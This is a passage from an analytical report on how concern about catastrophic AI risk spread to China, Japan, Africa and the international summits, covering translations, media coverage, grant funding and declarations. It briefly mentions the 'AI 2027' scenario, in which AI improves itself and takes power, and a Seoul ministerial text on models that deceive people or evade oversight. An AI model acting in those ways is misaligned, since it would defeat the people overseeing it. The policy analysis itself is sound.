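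The critics have a better case on access to models. Chege told the Brookings audience that frontier companies alone decide which parts of a model to release and to whom. If governments restrict release on security grounds, African researchers could lose the open models they use to build local tools and study safety. Abungu, Malonza and Adan, who also belong to the ILINA Program, think retraining these same open models could lead to catastrophe. Restricting release could therefore reduce that danger but increase dependence on a few foreign companies.

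Access to closed models for testing would ease part of this conflict. Safety institutes already examine some unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. Orembo notes that very few countries in the Global South belong to the institutes' network, and proposes a regional institute under the African Union. If that institute could test closed models in African languages, it could produce its own evidence about the risks of both the models and their deployment. African companies would still need permission to build on those models.

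## Did translated texts persuade readers?

People outside the English-speaking world have been able to read the founding network's main arguments for about a decade, first in translated books and later in online summaries. The evidence that they read these texts is much stronger than the evidence that they believed them. Readers may also accept only part of the argument. They may agree that AI will soon surpass people but not that it will be dangerous, or they may think the danger comes from another country's laboratories.

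### The books

Suhrkamp published a German edition of *Superintelligence* in 2014, the same year as the original. Editions followed in Chinese (CITIC Press, 2015), Spanish (Teell, 2016), Japanese (Nikkei, 2017) and French (Dunod, 2017). *Human Compatible* (2019), in which Stuart Russell proposes building AI that stays uncertain about what people want, came out in Chinese (CITIC) and German (mitp) in 2020 and in Japanese (Misuzu Shobo) in 2021. CITIC, a major Chinese publisher that belongs to a state-owned conglomerate, was therefore willing to publish on the subject well before official documents discussed loss of control.

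*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, makes the starkest case of the three. Before the English edition appeared, translations into at least eight languages were planned, including Chinese and Spanish but not yet French. MIRI also offered to pay translators to translate a long online supplement. It turned down purely machine-made translations because it did not want to send readers to pages it could not check.

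In Japan the publisher Hayakawa cut the price of the e-book to 99 yen for three days in October 2026, as ASCII.jp's *今だけ99円！急げ！！AI暴走時代の必読書『超知能AIをつくれば人類は滅亡する』限定値引き* (2026) ("Only 99 yen now!") announced. One Japanese reader of the book, Kyohei Mizutani, a former Google consultant who now leads AI work at a start-up, had thought that talk of extinction sounded like a conspiracy theory. In 日経BOOKプラス's *AIは本当に危険？* ("Is AI really dangerous?"), Mizutani recalls being shocked to find no way to argue that humanity would definitely not die out.

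Mizutani then read more widely and, in late October, posted reflections on X that received more than 2.1 million impressions. The book clearly changed what Mizutani took seriously, but being unable to rule out a catastrophe is much weaker than expecting one. Mizutani now recommends books that neither inflame the fear nor dismiss it. The post's popularity is even harder to attribute to the book because, as Mizutani points out, a series of cyberattacks had already made people nervous.

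By 2026, Japanese readers could also buy books arguing the opposite case. In April of that year, Soshisha published a translation of a sceptical book by the American computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *「AI過大評価社会」書評 「人間すら支配？」に明快な答え* (2026), a review on the Asahi newspaper's book site 好書好日, credits the book with a clear answer to the question of whether AI will come to rule people. Kodansha promotes a Japanese book on its site under the headline *超知能は人類を滅亡させない* ("Superintelligence will not wipe out humanity"). A list of translations shows which arguments were on sale, but not whether they persuaded readers.

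### Four essays in Chinese media

Online essays reach readers faster than books do, usually as summaries. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) examined how mainland Chinese media covered four such essays. Duff is a British diplomat who did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's Oxford institute. All four essays predict superintelligent AI within a few years but draw different lessons from that prediction.

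| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through a government project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
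| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario of an American–Chinese race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | The main dangers of powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the 61 sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The fullest coverage came from AI-focused accounts on the messaging service WeChat, each with millions of followers. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of "AI 2027" drew nearly 200,000 views, and discussions of Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000. State-affiliated bodies paid less attention. The Paper, a state-owned news outlet, published items on two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

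Duff classified 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on what they reported. Of all the sources, 43% mentioned rivalry between the United States and China. Duff thought the coverage was serious and sympathetic. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

That user was plainly alarmed, but Duff's 85% figure doesn't show that others were. It measures neutrality rather than sympathy, and a neutral source doesn't show whether its writer believes the argument, let alone whether its readers do. A writer may also summarise a frightening forecast because it attracts clicks. Part of the later interest in Aschenbrenner's essay came from news of his hedge fund's returns.

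The 61 sources are not independent judgements either. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), a LessWrong post, looked at nine Chinese items on the scenario, most of them published within a few days of its release. Several gave its length as 76 pages when it has 71, so their writers were probably copying from one another. View counts can also overstate the number of readers, since one person can open several summaries of the same essay.

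The nine items also show more disagreement than the word "neutral" suggests. Some writers treated "AI 2027" as a serious forecast, but others called it "semi-science fiction", scaremongering or an attempt to influence American policy. According to the post, most of the items drew little engagement, and the only full Chinese translation, produced by an AI model, had 105 views. The Zhihu thread had over 155,000 views within days, but its contributors seemed to be working from the English original.

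### What the summaries left out

Wall Street News, a large Chinese financial news service, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". Duff found that it kept his general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Chinese readers could learn from this version that such a government might use AI to hold power indefinitely, but not that Amodei was concerned about China in particular.

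Duff thinks writers and editors probably made such cuts themselves, and the LessWrong post gives the same explanation. The original essays are freely accessible in mainland China, and some Chinese writers discuss the rivalry openly, which would be odd if the state had ordered everyone to avoid it. In August 2026, for example, Sina Finance ran a column in which Yu Huashen, a Hong Kong fund manager, wrote that American chip export controls and competition over data centres could lead countries to neglect safety.

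Duff suggests a second reason, that the audience cares more about new technology than about geopolitics. This could explain why a short summary skips the subject, but not why a recruitment firm that translated Amodei's essay kept a passage but changed "CCP" to "large state entities", or why Wall Street News removed one paragraph from a long text. Caution is a better explanation for both. The LessWrong post also reports more discussion of China on personal blogs and small video channels, which get less oversight. One blogger who covered the rivalry in detail called China "East Big".

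The state is still partly responsible for this kind of caution, even if no official gives an instruction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping's remarks on living to 150. The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague, and another user's test suggested the removal was automatic. People who publish on such a platform have good reason to guess what its filters will catch.

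The cuts affect the argument as well as the politics. In "AI 2027", each country rushes because it fears that the other will win, and both neglect warning signs that their systems have goals of their own. The Chinese outlet AI Era published a version of the timeline without China. In that version, AI improves itself and begins to take power, but readers don't learn why people who see the danger fail to stop. A three-hour podcast interview with two of the scenario's writers was also shortened. An uploader posted only the first 46 minutes with Chinese subtitles, leaving out the sections on the race and misalignment. The uploader may have cut it for length, since everything after that point is missing.

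The warm reception that Duff found may also depend partly on Chinese editors leaving out the hostile passages, and it might not last if readers saw the full texts. AI Era described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", although he is a leading advocate of restricting chip sales to China. In the Zhihu thread, where people had apparently read the original, many complained that "AI 2027" was biased against China.

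### Surveys of the public and of researchers

Respondents in China are unusually optimistic about AI in international polls. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. This is weak evidence about whether people in China believe AI could cause a catastrophe. The Chinese respondents all had internet access, and people who do tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The question was also about everyday products, and a person can find a chatbot useful and still think that a much more capable system might escape control.

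In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some were asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. This figure combines answers from researchers in many countries, so it can't show whether those in China were more or less worried than others. The survey also predates most of the translations and summaries of the past two years.

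The survey has since become part of the argument that reaches Chinese readers. Yu cites it alongside Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and the 2023 extinction statement, and insists that the danger "is by no means scaremongering". Yu clearly believes the argument, and the column's references leave little doubt about where it came from. But Yu has a Canadian business degree and works in Hong Kong, so may have met these ideas without reading mainland summaries.

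News coverage shows which risks the press reports, though it is sometimes used as a substitute for opinion surveys. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles published between 2022 and 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model to identify the negative effects of AI reported in the articles and sort them by type. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common overall, though much less so in India and Israel. National media emphasise different dangers even when they share a language. The study doesn't show whether readers agree with the coverage, and it doesn't include translated news.

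### The reaction of September 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of rival American companies agreed. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), spoke to Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists about the proposal. They knew about the existential risks, but they saw loss of control as an American problem for now and cared much more about catching up with American models. Many thought Amodei's proposal was self-serving.

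Xu Zhijun, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, explained this calm to reporters by saying that Chinese AI may not yet be powerful enough to pose the catastrophic risks that American companies fear. Lin found this view widespread in the industry. The view implies that more capable systems could be dangerous, so these readers had accepted much of the Western argument without concluding that they should act on it. It was already hard to defend, because Chinese and American models had caused security breaches that summer.

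Distrust of the messenger also mattered. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who works to bring safety ideas into China, told Lin that Amodei's proposal looked hypocritical there because he also supports the export controls that already hold China back. The state-run Global Times treated the proposal as an attack, calling his warnings part of a Cold War script and drawing attention to the demand that many earlier summaries had left out. Yet that same month it treated a warning about extinction as news, running a fairly straight report on three Anthropic researchers' fear that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

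The Straits Times also reported that many people in China find doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western. Reporters' interviews are not a representative sample, and people may be guarded with foreign media. One of Lin's interviewees asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive. Even so, the specialists Lin interviewed are the kind of people most likely to have read the Western essays, and few of them were alarmed. In May, Duff had argued that wide, neutral discussion makes Chinese developers less likely to build advanced systems in ignorance of the danger. That is still plausible, but the September interviews suggest that developers can know about the danger and carry on much as before.

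### Do Chinese leaders and companies expect superintelligence?

The warnings will seem remote to anyone who doubts that superhuman AI is coming soon. For years, many Western specialists thought China's leaders and laboratories had such doubts. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that these specialists have become less certain. In a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, appears committed to building AGI. Chinese researchers have also published more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without people.

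Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, believes that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most observers realise. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and other companies have discussed self-improvement on calls with investors. Sheehan is more doubtful that China's political leaders take these ideas seriously. He told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a technology that can help a huge number of industries, and that China's main AI policy, "AI+", aims to combine it with manufacturing, research and other fields. He said Americans ask whether each new result means AGI is close, while China's leaders do not start by assuming that it is.

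Chorzempa and Sheehan can both be right, because Chorzempa describes companies and Sheehan describes the government. The evidence about companies is weakened by the fact that a founder speaking to investors has a reason to sound ambitious. Still, a private remark is better evidence than a public slogan, and several companies now state the same goal.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine human-level AI developing gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Qian connects this difference to China's strength in robotics and shortage of advanced chips. People who expect gradual progress have less reason to fear a sudden loss of control, because they expect to have time to notice and correct mistakes.

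Expecting AGI is different from fearing it. Chorzempa reports that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. A company could accept the forecast in "AI 2027" of how quickly AI will advance and still leave the safety problem to its competitors. That would be a poor result for these essays, which would have persuaded their readers about the technology but not about the danger.

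### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could measure persuasion directly with an experiment that gives randomly chosen Chinese readers a full translation of one essay, a version without the passages on China, or an unrelated article. They would ask readers how likely they think catastrophe is and how much they support limits on development, both before the reading and some weeks later. Comparing the first two groups would also show whether the cuts make the argument more convincing. Hoes and Gilardi have run similar experiments in Britain and the United States. In China, the answers would need to be anonymous and the questions would have to avoid naming the Party.

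Few readers have any say over AI policy, so a change in their average opinion might matter less than persuading one adviser. Duff, drawing on Sheehan's research, suggests that Chinese journalists and company researchers pass foreign debates on to regulators, as academics do. A policy draft that cited one of the essays would be good evidence that this had happened.

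## Did grants build lasting organisations? Funders and the case of Japan

A translated book can reach a reader in Osaka at little cost to its authors, but a reader who decides to work on catastrophic AI risk needs a salary. The grant records roughly fit the idea that money limited the spread of the concern, with organisations growing or stalling depending on whether donors paid for them. But a general shortage of money can't be the whole explanation, because the records also show that the largest donor could have paid for Japan's safety groups with a tiny part of its budget.

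### Where the money went

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimates that Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in public grants for AI safety in 2025 and would give about $1 billion in 2026. Jaan Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is smaller but publishes every grant and its amount. The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, announced its first awards in February 2026.

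| Funder and period | Total | To groups outside the main English-speaking countries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2025 | about $400 million | No breakdown by country | Unknown |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round, 2024 | $19.86 million | about $1.0 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round, 2026 | $63.64 million | about $7.2 million | 11% |
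| Future of Life Institute, through two of that fund's rounds, 2023–24 | about $2.5 million | None | 0% |
| Alignment Project, first round, 2026 | £27 million | No breakdown by country | Unknown |

This section counts the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia as the main English-speaking countries. Singapore and Kenya count as outside, although English is an official language in both. The two percentages for Tallinn's fund are approximate, because some groups work in one country and receive money through a charity in another. The totals come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page and its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2026 figure includes matching pledges, which the fund pays only if a group also raises money elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute also makes grants directly, so zero is not its overall share.

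About $5 million of the $7.2 million in 2026 was for continental Europe. The largest awards there were $1.58 million to Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group in Prague, and $1.5 million to PauseAI, a campaign registered in the Netherlands. Two groups in Singapore received $1.6 million, and the ILINA Program in Nairobi received $580,000, most of it as a matching pledge. The money for Asia and Africa therefore went to places where professionals already work in English. No group in China or Japan appears on the fund's lists since 2019.

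Coefficient Giving's individual grants give a rough idea of the scale of its funding. As Open Philanthropy, it recommended €53,000 for a ten-day bootcamp in Germany on machine learning and alignment. Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records that in March 2025 it recommended $1.65 million for a single shared research centre. A 2026 call for proposals offered $10–30 million with particular attention to poorer countries, but its subject was health and wellbeing, not catastrophe, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

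Some of the funded groups have lasted. Tallinn's fund has supported the Prague group in five rounds since 2022 and the Simon Institute in Geneva in four. The Singapore AI Safety Hub received its 2025 grant through another charity and its 2026 grant through its own, and the French Center for AI Safety made the same change between 2024 and 2026. A group with its own legal entity can hire people and sign leases. But a group that relies on repeated grants from one donor might close if that donor lost interest. Matching pledges are partly an attempt to prevent this.

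### Who gets to apply

Most of this money is formally open to foreigners. *Request for Proposals*, a Coefficient Giving call on AI governance that closed in January 2026, was open to applicants from anywhere. But the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research, which favours people its staff already know. Tallinn's fund requires non-profits to have charity status or a sponsor that has it. Applicants also normally must first get a small grant from one of a group of trusted individuals, though Survival and Flourishing Fund guidance puts the success rate at that stage above 95%.

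The Alignment Project drew applications from many more countries than it funded. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The winners came from eight, according to Griffin (2026) in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*. These figures don't show whether the other countries sent weaker proposals, fewer proposals or proposals that reviewers undervalued. The institute had planned another round for summer 2026 but now considers a similar programme unlikely that year, according to its page *The Alignment Project*.

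New groups and individuals often depend on small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund has made over 820 since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. It is closing, and its successor will start with about $1 million in seed money, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. A researcher in a country without an established group has few other places to apply for a first grant.

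### Why foreign grants are hard to use in China

China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations took effect in January 2017 and put the police in charge of supervising them. It covers foundations, think tanks and other non-profits from outside the mainland. Such a group can open a registered office only if an approved Chinese state body agrees to supervise it. Otherwise it can run a temporary activity, normally for up to a year, with an eligible Chinese partner that files the plan with the police. If it has done neither, people and organisations in China may not accept its money for activities there.

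The law also bans foreign groups from funding political activities, but doesn't clearly define the term. A Chinese agency that agrees to supervise a foreign foundation takes on some responsibility for what the foundation does, and has little to gain from a project about uncontrollable AI. Exchanges between universities and scientific institutes come under separate rules, so it is much easier for Tsinghua and Berkeley professors to write a joint paper than for a donor in San Francisco to pay an independent researcher in Beijing.

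American donors are also limited in where they can give. Tallinn's fund can support charities in any country not "considered adversarial to the US", a description that very probably includes China. The fund has instead supported work on China by organisations in other countries. The Oxford China Policy Lab received $1.6 million in 2026, including a matching pledge, and the organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety received about $1.1 million in two grants in 2024.

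Foreign money paid for some of the meetings, while Chinese universities and state laboratories paid the Chinese scientists who attended. This helps explain why independent safety researchers in China have almost no funding, and why the organisations that have lasted there are close to the state. Even a legal grant could do harm if it made local advocates look like agents of outsiders, since Acharya's work suggests that an idea then spreads less well.

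### From reading group to research job

Field-builders usually try to move people through four steps:

1. A reading group introduces the arguments to people who are curious.
2. A course teaches them the technical or policy background.
3. A fellowship pairs them with an experienced researcher for a few months.
4. A laboratory, university or non-profit hires them.

Each step is smaller and more expensive than the one before. A reading group needs a room and a volunteer, while a job needs years of salary. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which belongs to the second step, teaches the engineering skills for technical safety work. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1 million for it in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). Others can run the same curriculum, as volunteers have in Tokyo.

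MATS, an American programme, provides the third step. In a 2024 talk to Japan's AI Alignment Network, one of its leaders, Ryan, reported that it had trained 213 people and had accepted 7% of applicants to its latest round. None of its participants at the time came from Japan. Ryan suggested courses in Japanese, a shared office and money to sponsor researchers. Ryuichi Maruyama of the network replied that few people in Japan yet had a strong interest in alignment.

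Language therefore limits who can get started in the field. Most of the reading is in English, and so are the interviews, the mentoring and the forums where people hear about openings. A Japanese engineer who would do good safety research may never finish the first reading list. Translation helps with the reading, but not much with a fellowship in Berkeley.

The field also loses people after they are trained. If all the jobs are in London and California, a successful local course trains people to leave, and those who stay may find no work. In the August 2026 appeal *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, Koskinen knew of about a dozen people who came to Japan from overseas, did about six months of independent safety research, failed to find funding and left the field. Some had completed MATS or ARENA, so donors had already paid for their training. Koskinen guesses that the real number of such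 cases is two to four times higher.

### What the Japanese government built

Japan's government was active in AI diplomacy before most of the country's volunteers had organised. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 as host of the G7. That October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 agreed principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, companies should test for biological and cyber risks, and for models that copy themselves or train other models, a risk close to the network's fear of losing control. The code is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

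The Japanese AI Safety Institute opened on 14 February 2024. It develops evaluation methods and standards and works with institutes abroad, but does not regulate companies. Its secretariat is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. According to Koskinen, it had 31 staff in April 2026, some of whom also held other posts and many of whom were on loan from companies and ministries. The near-term target is 60 staff, and the prime minister has asked for an institute on the scale of Britain's, with about 200.

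The institute's funding has grown much faster, from ¥380 million (about $2.4 million) in the government's extra budget for the 2024 financial year to ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in the one for 2025. It has published guides to evaluating and attacking AI systems, a guidebook on data quality, comparisons with American standards and an open-source testing tool. It has signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic. As of August 2026, it had published no tests of frontier models.

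The institute's research partners work mainly on making ordinary systems reliable. AISI Japan's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists projects at national laboratories on guidelines, methods for evaluating AI in particular fields, a dataset for testing language models, and using web searches to check what models write. This work could improve tests of dangerous abilities, but none of these subjects is specific to catastrophic risk.

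Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. It directs the government to plan for both the use of AI and its risks, and calls on companies to cooperate, but sets no penalties. An AI Basic Plan followed in December and ordered the institute to double its staff immediately. Japan has thus reached the stage of organisation, with a staffed public body and a large budget, but its law creates no real obligation for developers to look for catastrophic risks.

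### What the volunteers built

People in Japan began holding AI safety gatherings in 2018, and these became more regular after AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023. AI Safety Tokyo runs a monthly study group in English, which it describes as pitched at the interested technical layperson. Its website directs people who would rather talk in Japanese to the AI Alignment Network.

The network has closer ties to Japanese science. Takahashi, its chair, works at Keio University and the national research institute RIKEN, and advised a ministry on draft AI research guidelines in 2017. Ryota Kanai, a co-founder, runs a neuroscience and AI company. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a director, leads the work on symbiosis with superintelligence. By June 2024 about 100 people were active in the network's online workspace, and volunteers had started study groups and a contest for scenarios about superintelligence.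 That July the network launched what it described as the first Japanese-language introductory course on alignment.

Takahashi's goal for the following 18 months was to make AI safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan. Koskinen's account suggests poor results, since AI risks, especially existential ones, were still "almost unheard of" among politicians and the public in August 2026. Others were more hopeful, including Ajay, a research engineer in Tokyo, who points to a major newspaper that put a recent security incident involving OpenAI on its front page and mentioned a proposal for international control of AI. News of real incidents may have drawn more public attention to AI risks than the courses did.

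Other groups have appeared since, including AGI Hub, the Tokyo branch of a training programme called TARA, and Shiba AI Lab, which does technical research. Volunteers run most of the groups. Japan had about 80 AI safety events in the year to August 2026, and ARENA's Tokyo class had more than 20 students. This is a lot of activity for people with other jobs, and it shows that the first two steps can run on very little money.

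Volunteers have found it harder to keep their work going. Japan hosted an annual international conference on technical AI safety from 2023, but the organiser, Noeon Research, moved it to Oxford in 2026. Koskinen thinks Tokyo lost the conference because the city had no funded community to support it.

### Koskinen's case for money

Koskinen estimates that Japan's non-profit groups need another $2.1 million for 2027 to help them hire about 35 researchers and 10 other staff. A mid-career researcher in Japan costs about $60,000 a year, including taxes and insurance, compared with $105,000 to $140,000 for a junior one in the United States. Employing 45 people for a full year at $60,000 each would cost $2.7 million, so the plan must depend partly on other income, lower pay or posts that start during the year.

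The sum is small beside what donors spend elsewhere, at about half of one percent of Coefficient Giving's estimated public AI safety grants in 2025. Open Philanthropy paid about $250,000 towards an office and events in Toronto, according to its grant notice. In December 2025 a single Canadian research team received $412,500, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Koskinen estimates that removing all of the Japanese groups' operational bottlenecks would take at least $426,000.

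American donors have funded some work in Japan. Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in May 2025 to help an American charity open an office there, but Good Ventures' *Renaissance Philanthropy* (2025) shows that the money was for research and innovation in general. Another $204,009 paid for Japanese policymakers to visit Ghana to learn about health aid. People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 applications for AI safety funding in 2026 but received only tiny grants for venue fees.

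The state institute's $56 million doesn't help these groups either, because the institute has no grant programme. The government's other research money goes through contracts and computing subsidies designed for companies and consortia. Koskinen thinks persuading officials to change this would take a lot of effort and one-to-one networking, and knows nobody who wants to do it as a volunteer.

Koskinen runs one of the organisations that would benefit from more funding, and discloses this. The spreadsheet behind the estimates is public, but the forecasts of what more money would achieve are guesses. The failed applications are better evidence, although they can't show whether the donors were wrong to reject them.

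### Ajay's reply

Ajay argues that money will change nothing until Japan has a strategy, meaning a research speciality that suits the country, meets a need of its government and would give talented people a reason to move there. Ajay's employer has a contract with the institute and the Cabinet Office to build a place to test frontier models, so the criticism comes from someone who knows the officials. The contract also shows that testing such models is now part of the government's plans.

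The main comparison is with Singapore, which chose to specialise in checking AI systems. Its safety hub built a prototype for verifying what AI models do, and Neo Research, a project that began there, audited a DeepSeek model and drew Chinese media coverage for the audit. FAR.AI then opened its first foreign office in Singapore in July 2026. Ajay contrasts this with Japan's institute, whose staff did not appear on panels at major safety events. But South Korea's institute tests every model in a national competition twice a year.

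Singapore is a poor example of strategy without money. Tallinn's fund awarded or pledged $336,000 to the hub in 2025, before most of these successes, and $1.6 million to the hub and Neo Research in 2026. The total is nearly $2 million, close to what Koskinen wants for all of Japan. Most of that money, however, came after the visible results. The Philippines fits Ajay's argument better. Researchers there advised lawmakers on an AI bill, and their groups do not appear in the fund's lists, though they may have had other donors.

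The evidence supports Koskinen on the non-profits. They hold 80 events a year but lose trained researchers because they lack the money to pay them, and volunteers with full-time jobs have little time to write a national strategy. Ajay's claim fits the state institute better, since its budget grew 23-fold but it has not published a test of a frontier model. Most of that money is recent, so the institute may still publish one. If it doesn't, the reason will be what officials asked it to do, since it already has enough money for the work.

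A shortage of money therefore did little to limit attention to the subject in Japan, but it did limit how many people could make a career of it. It is less clear why donors left the gap open when filling it would have cost so little. They may not have known the applicants, or they may have shared Ajay's doubts about what the researchers would work on. Singapore's experience suggests that a donor could find out by giving a few hundred thousand dollars to one Tokyo group with a definite research plan, spread over several years so that its staff could afford to stay.

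## Did summits and safety institutes keep their original purpose?

Governments can spend more on catastrophic risk than most donors can, but their programmes change when new ministers take over. Britain called the first AI summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The number of signatories grew from 29 at that summit to 91 at the one in India in February 2026. Critics think this growth diluted the original concern, because newcomers had other priorities and hosts wrote texts that everyone could sign. Defenders reply that most governments would not have kept coming to meetings that were only about catastrophe.

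### What the declarations contain

| Summit | Who signed | Extreme risks in the text | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | "Catastrophic" harm and "issues of control" | Study shared risks, develop national policies, meet again |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither text | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Work on risk thresholds before the Paris summit; connect the safety institutes |
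| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not Britain or the United States | None | A platform for public-interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States | None | Voluntary schemes to share tools, resources and training |

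The summits dealt with other subjects besides catastrophe from the start. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories described fairness, bias and privacy as "critically important" before they turned to frontier models. They then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and of problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". China and the United States had thus both accepted a text that used the founding network's vocabulary. The signatories took on few duties. They resolved to study the risks together and make their own policies, and they encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure dangerous capabilities.

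A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but not China. So from the start, China took part in the broad political declaration but not in the practical work of testing models.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. Ministers from a larger group signed a separate statement the next day. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time. The hosts also widened the agenda by making innovation and inclusivity equal priorities with safety.

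Yet the ministers in Seoul were more precise about extreme risk than the Bletchley signatories had been. According to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), which reproduces all three Seoul texts, they recognised that a model might deceive people, get around its safeguards, or copy and adapt itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

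The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) sets out six priorities, among them wider access to AI, sustainability and the future of work. One short paragraph covers safety. In it, the signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They did not mention weapons or loss of control. A footnote in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits. Autonomous weapons, which Abungu and colleagues see as a danger to Africa, were therefore outside the summits' scope.

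The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that neither the United States nor Britain signed the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain was partly objecting to the dilution of the summits' original subject, which the American government wanted to discuss less.

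Both countries rejoined the signatories a year later in New Delhi, where the text called for even less. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) contains neither "safety" nor "risk". Its nearest equivalent is a paragraph on "secure and trusted AI", which supports technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

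On Friday, 20 February, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The New Delhi Declaration came out late the next day with American and Chinese support, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. It created no global governance, which may be why the Americans could accept it. The declaration had 88 endorsements from countries and organisations when it came out, and three more had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

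India also obtained two voluntary commitments from AI companies. One is on sharing data on how people use AI (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026), and the other is on better testing in different languages and local settings. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

The summit series now competes with other meetings for the same ministers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes about six weeks in 2026 in which the G7 leaders met the heads of frontier AI companies at Évian in France, all 193 UN members had the chance to discuss AI in Geneva, and China prepared its own conference in Shanghai. The UN dialogue is due to continue in New York in 2027. Governments no longer need the summit series to discuss catastrophic risk, but it isn't the main subject of any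 of these other meetings either.

### What companies promised in Seoul

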